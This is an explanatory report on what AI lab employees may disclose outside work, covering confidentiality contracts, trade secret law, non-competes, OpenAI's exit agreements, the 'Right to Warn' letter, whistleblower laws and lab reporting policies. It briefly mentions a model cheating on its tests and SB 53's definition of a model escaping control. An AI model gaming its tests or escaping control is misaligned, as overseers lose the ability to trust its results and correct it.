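# What AI lab staff may say about their work outside the company

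## What a conversation can give away

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Their researchers know things that would be very valuable to competitors, and many of their friends and former colleagues work for those competitors. Contracts, company rules and professional custom limit what they may say outside the office. Leaking means telling an outsider non-public information without permission, though people often disagree afterwards about whether the speaker had it. OpenAI dismissed employees over alleged leaking in 2024 and over alleged mishandling of sensitive information in 2026.

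### Weights and insights

Weights are the billions of numbers inside a trained model that determine how it turns an input into an output. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes. That is too much for anyone to pass on in conversation, so a thief has to copy the file. A company can therefore keep it on a few servers and watch for large transfers.

An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to build or train a model better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, points out that such knowledge sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories all at once. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while other insights can be explained in a few sentences. The researchers saw no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. Their example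 is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The Chinchilla result, which DeepMind published in 2022, can be explained in a paragraph. Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. If C is fixed, a lab has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Earlier work at OpenAI had favoured bigger models, recommending that a lab with ten times the compute build a model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models and found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion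 tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute.

Anyone running a large training programme in 2021 could have acted on a one-sentence summary of DeepMind's result on model size, "your models are too big, feed them more text". Buck, a safety researcher who works outside the labs, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the result before DeepMind published it. Buck leaves open whether they heard it or worked it out themselves, and either is plausible.

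Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately. An insight takes longer to become useful but stays useful for longer, because its new owner can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved each one it built afterwards if it had the chips, data and engineers to use the method. Most strangers at a party lack these resources and can do nothing with a training trick, while the people who can do the most with it are researchers at other labs.

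People disagree about how much such secrets are worth in total. The RAND study cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Buck, writing in spring 2026, doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the closed ones despite smaller budgets. Buck guesses that, for safety work, full access to one lab's private information would help about as much as seeing all semi-public AI news, including rumours, 2.5 months early. A competitor might value that head start much more. Buck also concedes that developers of open-weight models probably trained them in part on the outputs of stronger models, so the gap in algorithms may be wider than the gap in performance. One commenter on Buck's post had the impression that labs have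 kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more information passes between labs than from labs to open research.

### What staff know, from easy to hard to pass on

Personnel news is the easiest to pass on because nobody needs to understand machine learning to share or follow it. Recruiters can use news about who is about to resign or which team is miserable, and other people often find it interesting. Three current and two former DeepMind employees discussed sinking morale and rivals' job offers with the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

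Plans and release dates are nearly as easy to give away, since naming a month is enough. They also lose their value quickly, because a launch date is useless after the launch. News of delays gets out too. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule in August 2026.

A lab employee who mentions a model's compute budget may unintentionally reveal the model's size. The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, or D = 20N. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the compute budget is C = 120N², and the number of weights, N, is the square root of C/120. A budget of 5.9 × 10²³ operations gives 70 billion weights, which is the size of Chinchilla. The estimate is only a starting point, because labs often depart from the rule, for instance by training a small model on extra text so that it takes less compute to run.

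Failures may be the most underrated thing a conversation can give away. "We tried that and it didn't work" describes no method, but it can save a competitor months of experiments, and researchers seldom publish what didn't work. Buck gives the example of the discovery that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew this well before outsiders did. A researcher could have given it away by looking bored when someone else proposed the idea.

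Positive results also give information away, because people who learn that an approach worked know what to pursue. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, came out in September 2024. The project had existed under the name Q* since at least November 2023, and Buck counts ten months of secrecy. During that time, the sentence "reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning works" would have been valuable even without an explanation of how. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew. If so, staff were guarding a secret they thought was common knowledge, which makes carelessness more likely.

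Safety problems are hard to place on this scale. An employee can say in one sentence that a model cheated on its tests, but it would take an afternoon to explain how a lab trains a model's character and how that training interacts with the training that makes the model more capable. Buck ranks this kind of knowledge as the most important thing that employees have and outsiders lack, well above architecture and algorithms. Much of it is also commercially sensitive, so a rule that protects training methods from competitors will tend to hide them from safety researchers elsewhere as well.

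Judgement is the hardest thing to give away in conversation. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes the most coveted researchers as having a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing and experience running enormous experiments. Talk conveys little of either, so a rival who wants them has to hire the researcher.

### Who is listening

Rivals often hire each other's staff. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% joined one of three direct competitors (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one it lost, down from about twelve in the spring of 2023. The count leaves out managers and executives and may miss people with no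 public profile.

| Company | Hires per departure, research and advanced engineering (Zeki) | Retention of staff hired in the previous two years (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

The retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

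Some of the people who moved had held highly sensitive jobs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, left for OpenAI. The same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. Barret Zoph left the startup Thinking Machines in January, rejoined OpenAI and was leaving again by June. These moves don't imply that anyone took secrets along, but a Gemini researcher who has lunch with a former boss may now be talking to an OpenAI employee.

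AI researchers stay in touch after they change jobs. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described the most sought-after researchers as a small set who "all know each other", in a passage reproduced in iTiger's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*. An excerpt from the same article in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* adds that researchers from rival companies have shared group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there. Researchers also meet at conferences. At a RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, experts in AI and security put human contact at the top of their worries, including careless talk at conferences and social events. They were rating risks rather than counting leaks, and claims about what circulates at San Francisco parties are hard to check.

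The effect of a remark depends on who hears it. Suppose a researcher says that the last big training run failed. A friend at a rival lab can drop a similar experiment or stop hurrying a release. A journalist can print it, which informs investors and every rival at once. An academic may redirect a project and eventually publish something that reveals why. An outside evaluator, an independent organisation such as METR that tests a lab's models or investigates its incidents, may find evidence in the failure about whether the lab's safety claims are accurate. A government official may be entitled to hear some of it. Buck notes that a California law, SB 53, requires companies to report every three months on risks from models they use internally. The researcher's partner has probably just asked about work, and can't use the answer unless they work at another lab.

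Remarks can also spread beyond their first audience. Buck often gets good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. Some listeners draw out information through ordinary conversation without revealing their purpose, which intelligence officers call elicitation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable to it because their culture rewards technical discussion. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expressed his fear of foreign espionage by writing that, on the current course, the leading Chinese labs would be in San Francisco and London.

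### Contract, policy and custom

Three things restrain a researcher in these settings. One is a confidentiality agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to disclose or misuse the employer's non-public information. It can bind people after they leave, and courts can enforce it within limits set by trade secret law and whistleblower protections.

Company policy sets day-to-day rules for staff, such as who may open a document or who must approve a conference talk. Management can change a policy without anyone's signature and can dismiss a person who ignores it. A policy is much harder to enforce against someone who has resigned.

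Custom is unwritten and carries no formal penalty, but it probably settles most cases, because nobody consults a contract in the middle of a conversation. It also differs between circles. Buck finds that lab researchers who belong to the AI safety community usually share only what their employers would approve of, while others occasionally volunteer what sound like important proprietary secrets. This is one well-connected person's experience, and the people who confide in Buck are not a random sample. But all these researchers presumably signed some kind of agreement, so the contract alone does not explain the difference.

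### What the public can know about the rules

The labs have published little of their internal policy on this. The firmest evidence comes from agreements that have become public, companies' own statements and court filings. Press reports cover more ground but usually rely on unnamed staff. For example, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work on generative AI. According to Nolan, DeepMind answered that it was updating its policies and remained committed to publishing, which confirms a change but not the six-month embargo. Accounts by current and former staff can be the most vivid source, but each describes one team at one time.

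Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for insights. The second includes need-to-know sharing (access only for those whose own work requires it) and security training. They consulted twenty experts and gathered comments through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Their recommendations are therefore not evidence that labs have adopted these measures.

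Court cases are biased too, because they mostly involve losses that leave a trace, such as a download recorded in a server log, rather than something said at a conference dinner. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes recent disputes in which companies allege that departing employees took model-related secrets in their last days and hid the data transfers.

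## Confidentiality contracts and their legal limits

### What staff sign

Most labs keep their standard employment contracts private, but American technology companies tend to use very similar ones. A new employee usually signs a confidentiality agreement that also gives the company ownership of what they invent at work.

The most important part of a confidentiality contract is its definition of confidential information. Lawyers draft it broadly to cover any non-public information about the company's technology, plans, finances and partners, whether or not it is marked "confidential". The usual exceptions are for information that the employee already had, that someone else later supplies lawfully, or that becomes public through no fault of the employee. A researcher who leaks a result therefore can't defend later remarks about it by saying it is already public. Confirming a rumour can also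 break the agreement, because outsiders then know that the rumour is true.

Employees promise to keep the information private and not to use it for anyone else's benefit. Someone who joins a rival and uses their former employer's unpublished method for filtering training data breaks the second promise, even if they never disclose the method. Both promises normally continue after the employee leaves, often indefinitely.

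Anyone who leaves must return laptops, notes and files and delete copies from personal accounts. This is the easiest duty to enforce, because copying a file leaves a record. Counihan and colleagues advise AI companies to demand sworn certifications from people who leave, examine their accounts, and have new hires certify that they bring nothing from a former employer. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), one of the few internal rulebooks a lab has published, lists as misconduct both unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of a former employer's confidential documents at OpenAI.

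Courts limit what a contract can define as confidential. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce a trading firm's agreement that treated almost anything usable in the securities business as confidential, because it would in effect have barred Brown from the profession. A lab that defined all knowledge of how to train language models as confidential would risk the same result.

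### Non-competes and paid notice

Non-competes are promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce them against ordinary employees since 1872. Since 2024, state law has also made it unlawful to put one in an employment contract and has declared existing ones void wherever the employee signed them. A researcher in San Francisco can leave Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday, so labs there have to rely on confidentiality duties for the protection that a waiting period provides elsewhere.

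English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as its trade secrets. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. According to former employees, six months was common for people working on Gemini, and some senior researchers got a year. DeepMind kept paying some of them during the non-compete. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. British employers can get much the same effect with a long notice period on "garden leave", during which the employee stays on the payroll but does no work and can't start a job elsewhere.

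After a year away, what a researcher knows about release dates is worthless, and much of what they know about experiments is stale. The delay does less to protect a general result like Chinchilla, which would still have been useful to a rival a year later. The researcher also loses a year of work in a fast-moving field. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him every week in despair over how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

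### What counts as a trade secret

A contract binds only the people who signed it. Trade secret law can also apply to a rival company that received the information, but it covers less information. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

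Before DeepMind published it, the Chinchilla result would probably have qualified as a trade secret. But trade secret law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so if OpenAI's researchers worked out the result from their own experiments, DeepMind had no claim against them. Once DeepMind published the paper, the result was no longer secret and lost its protection.

The "reasonable measures" requirement gives companies a legal reason to train staff and police what they say. Judges ask whether the company used confidentiality agreements, limited access, marked sensitive documents and told employees what to protect. If a lab knew its staff discussed training runs at parties and did nothing, the next person it sued could cite that in their defense, even if they had copied its entire code base. Managers therefore have a reason to react even to a harmless remark. But the law doesn't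 require perfection, so a company can't honestly claim that the law forces it to fire everyone who slips.

The law also leaves employees free to use their general skill, knowledge, training and experience. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a leading summary of American law, puts these outside trade secret protection even when the employer paid for them. Knowing how to debug an unstable training run is a general skill, for example, while the particular settings that stabilised one company's unreleased model may be a secret. In less clear cases, courts look at how specific the information is, whether others in the field know it and whether the employee had it before taking the job. In California, a company that sues over a trade secret must identify it with reasonable particularity before it can demand the other side's documents, which discourages claims to own "everything about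 reinforcement learning".

In *Faccenda Chicken v. Fowler* (1986), a dispute over a poultry seller's prices and routes, the English Court of Appeal held that a former employee who made no express promise of confidentiality must still protect trade secrets and similarly sensitive information, but not everything that was confidential during the job.

Some American courts have blocked people from taking a similar job at a competitor, on the theory that they would inevitably use what they knew. California's courts reject that theory. The federal act doesn't allow a judge to stop someone from taking a job, and a judge can set conditions on the new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not just because the person knows a lot.

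### A failed method, told to a friend

Suppose a lab tries a published method for training models on long tasks, spends $30 million on a large run and gains nothing. At dinner, one of its researchers tells a friend at a rival lab, "We tried that at scale and it doesn't work." The friend's team cancels a similar run.

Although the method is public, the fact that it fails at scale is not. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, covers almost exactly this case. It counts the results of long and expensive research as a potential secret when they prove that a process will not work. The rival could have learned the same thing honestly, but information that takes a $30 million experiment to discover is not readily available. The claim would fail if another lab had already published the same failure, and it would be weak if the first lab routinely let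 its staff discuss results with outsiders.

If the failure is a secret, the researcher has breached a duty by disclosing it. The friend is also at risk, because a person may not use a secret if they know, or have reason to know, that it came from someone bound to keep it, and the friend knows where the researcher works. The friend's employer could also be liable if it uses the secret.

Any of this would be hard to prove. The lab would have to learn about the dinner and then show that the rival cancelled its run because of it, and the main evidence would be that the run never took place. The size of the award is also uncertain. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Chicago let the software company Epic Systems keep $140 million for the research costs that a competitor had avoided. Three years later, in *Syntel v. TriZetto*, the federal appeals court in New York threw out a $285 million award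 of the same kind.

The researcher could still lose their job despite these difficulties. The remark probably breaks the confidentiality agreement even if it revealed no trade secret. Most American employees also work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them for any lawful reason without first proving a breach in court.

A vaguer remark, such as "I wouldn't bet on that method", is closer to professional judgement, although a friend may guess the reason for it. Objecting would be even harder if the researcher had changed jobs and declined to propose the method at the new company. During *Waymo v. Uber*, a 2018 trial over self-driving car technology, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to get a frontal lobotomy before moving to the next job.

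### What an employer may not forbid

Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay and working conditions with each other, and often when they speak to unions or reporters. Supervisors don't have this protection. In California, employers can't stop staff from disclosing their wages or working conditions, but this right doesn't cover proprietary information. An engineer may tell a friend, "My team worked every weekend for two months." Adding "because the new model kept failing its coding tests" could disclose proprietary information.

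A company may not stop people from going to the authorities either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, prohibits anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied this rule to private companies as well. In 2023 it fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

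The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosing a secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer has to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements or in a policy the agreements refer to. If it doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who wasn't given the notice.

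The immunity gives little help to an AI researcher who fears a danger that breaks no law, because it applies only to suspected violations. It covers disclosures to government officials and lawyers, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who is unsure can therefore usually get advice from a lawyer before doing anything else.

*Doe v. Google* tested how far a large technology company's confidentiality rules could go. An anonymous Google employee sued in 2016 under a California statute that lets workers seek civil penalties on the state's behalf. Doe and two other workers, one of them placed at Google by a staffing agency, argued that the company treated nearly everything about itself as confidential. They said the rules barred staff from using their ordinary knowledge in a new job, reporting violations of law, or discussing pay and conditions. The complaint also alleged that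 an employee would need Google's approval to publish a novel about someone working at a Silicon Valley technology company.

A trial judge dismissed much of a case against Google over its confidentiality agreement, ruling that federal labour law overrode the state claims. A California appeals court reversed that decision in 2020. In January 2022 a San Francisco judge ruled that the agreement broke state labour law, and Google settled for $27 million in 2023. No appeals court had ruled on the agreement itself before the settlement, so other companies know that broad wording is risky but have no binding list of forbidden clauses.

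### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a promise can bar even true statements that reveal no secrets. Many companies offer extra severance pay in return for one, but OpenAI threatened to take away equity that the employees had already earned.

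*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published soon afterwards, quotes the main clauses. Employees agreed not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", accepted liability for all damages from a breach, and promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". This secrecy meant that outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. By the post's estimate, more than 500 people may have signed, though the list behind that number was incomplete and included people whose status nobody outside the company knew.

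Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused. He understood from the paperwork that he would lose the equity within 60 days if he did. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) valued the equity at nearly $2 million.

OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. It dropped the clauses from future contracts and released former staff, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders. Some of the release emails freed the recipient from the non-disparagement clause, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One former employee noticed that their email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they had to ask permission to announce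 the release.

Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. AIWI records that Anthropic removed the terms and promised not to enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns.

Non-disparagement clauses may have restrained staff less than ordinary confidentiality agreements did. In a comment on the *Canaries* post, a former OpenAI employee who went on to work at METR recalled never worrying about the financial penalty, and thought that confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism on safety because they cover anything a person saw inside the company. A non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. The commenter also named informal pressure, such as a lab becoming less keen to collaborate, and the wish to remain a neutral expert. Kokotajlo's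 choice shows that the threat to equity was serious for some people, but removing the non-disparagement clause may have left the larger obstacle in place.

In July 2024 the Washington Post obtained a letter in which OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. They alleged that the company's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The waiver closely resembles the one in the Monolith case. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025). AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts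 of interest.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The blogger thezvi reprinted the full letter and some of the replies in *OpenAI #8*.

The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI labs to account while governments did so little to oversee them. It said that confidentiality agreements kept insiders from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to act. It also said that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks didn't involve any.

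"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter, asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not use non-disparagement agreements or threats to equity to stop criticism about risk. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against someone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

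The fourth principle drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which he called "obviously crazy". He argued that the labs had long tolerated public worry about catastrophic AI on the understanding that employees didn't share confidential information, and that the letter put this trust at risk. He thought a narrower request to discuss risk without disclosing secrets would have been enough.

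His description leaves out the signatories' condition that people should first go through an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should avoid revealing more than necessary. No such process existed at the time, and until a company built one, the signatories wanted employees to stay free to go to the public. The letter largely left it to the employee to decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. The employee could be wrong, and a published training method can't be made secret again. But a narrow right to discuss risk without confidential material would be of little use to someone whose only evidence was an internal test result. thezvi considered the other requests reasonable but doubted that the fourth was a good idea, and suggested that some rules are best left in place for people to break in an extreme case and take the consequences.

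### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, what those people may report, and to whom.

California's *SB 53*, in effect since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that stop "covered employees" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees.

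The definitions narrow this considerably. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) points out that a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out falls outside the definition, however large.

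The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might mean only a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and a court may eventually have to decide. The law does not cover contractors, although labs often use them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

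SB 53 also helps other employees indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, so an engineer who reasonably believes that a lab has misdescribed its safety testing can tell the attorney general, even if fewer than 50 lives are at risk. This protection doesn't cover public statements. The Institute for Law & AI thinks employees had never had such protection for correcting their companies' safety claims.

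The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, defined by SB 53 as one with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a greater threat because the employee can seek damages and a court order. In January 2026 the institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, meaning companies that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It counted only OpenAI as large. More companies have probably qualified since then as training runs have grown.

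The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. From August 2026 it also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission opened a secure tool for reporting them in November 2025. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and a contract can't waive its protections. It also protects people who go to the press if reports through the proper channels brought no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

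Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the directive, so DeepMind's London staff rely mainly on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The Act covers dangers to anyone's health or safety as well as illegal conduct, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a responsible person inside the company. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their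 job back with double back pay, and no contract or arbitration clause could waive these rights.

Arbitration clauses move disputes out of public courts. Transformer describes how Meta used one to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a book critical of the company.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill and consider its standard of danger much broader than California's, since it sets no minimum number of deaths. However, they object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Under that wording, an employee might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They also note that an employee of an independent testing organisation who has no contract with the lab would probably not be protected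 against the lab. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the public.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill, but the full Senate had not (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), so the proposed protections were still not law. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also included a whistleblower section. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing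 that they could expose trade secrets.

None of these laws would protect the researcher who told a friend at a rival lab about the failed method. Even if the failure had revealed a danger, the friend would have no authority to deal with it.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower document that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company promises to take as its models become more capable. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published at that time. The comparison below draws on the text of OpenAI's policy and, for Anthropic, on AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

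| Clause | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct and AI safety concerns of any kind | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| Who receives reports | For safety concerns, the compliance team, which can involve senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan |
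| Complaints about the people in charge | No separate route for complaints about senior leaders | Anthropic's president, if the complaint is about the officer |
| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline that allows two-way contact | Anonymous reports through an outside provider, Navex |
| Retaliation | Banned, with penalties up to dismissal | Banned; the company treats internal reports of a breach as legally protected |
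| Checks on the system | No published commitment | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI's policy is broader, but Anthropic's has more built-in checks. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive, so an employee with concerns about the company's leadership may want to report to someone more independent.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports differently from safety concerns. For a misconduct report, it opens a fact-finding process and aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which under the policy is not a formal investigation. An employee who reports that a model is unsafe to release may therefore learn that the proper executives considered the matter and disagreed.

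OpenAI's staff may also go to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy gives regulators, law enforcement and Congress as examples, and mentions reports to California's attorney general about catastrophic safety issues. It mentions the press only in its appendix for the European Union, under the directive's conditions. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and the company cites national security as a reason.

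In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revised policy significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI found no written commitment to some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. It also doubted that an employee could enforce OpenAI's promises in court where no statute backs them, because at-will contracts usually leave management free to decide. OpenAI may do more in practice than the policy promises.

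AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious, even internally. Its article on Anthropic cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done the same. These figures describe different groups of people, so they can't reliably show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation, although combining them would suggest it makes retaliation about six times as likely. A company also has little chance to retaliate against someone whose report it never hears about.

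By January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI told the institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private.

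## Information tiers, need-to-know and confidentiality training

A contract that covers all non-public information gives a researcher little help in deciding what to say at a party, because almost anything they could mention about work is non-public and most of it is harmless. A company that wants staff to apply the rule has to tell them which projects are sensitive and who may discuss them. Staff also need an answer they can give when an outsider asks about their work.

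Conjecture, a London AI safety startup much smaller than the frontier labs, published its internal rules on this in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), omitting only the computer security measures.

### How Conjecture's policy worked

An infohazard is information that does harm when it spreads. Conjecture's policy covered only infohazards that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These included code, techniques and theories that make training faster. Staff also had to hide that Conjecture had used a published technique to speed up training, or was even interested in using one. Anyone could read about the technique, but news that a serious team was trying it would draw attention to it. The policy did not cover facts that would merely embarrass the company.

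Conjecture classed every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, and the list could include outsiders. Private projects could be shared with whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Conjecture discouraged this tier because it is unclear exactly who belongs to a group. Staff could discuss public projects with anyone, though the company still asked for discretion.

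Conjecture classified whole projects where it could, because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. This made many harmless facts secret along with the dangerous ones. The people who knew a secret could agree in writing that certain facts about it were safe to share more widely, and those facts then counted as private rather than secret.

The project's leader chose the tier with an "infohazard coordinator", who knew every secret in the company. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and named three successors in order. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse.

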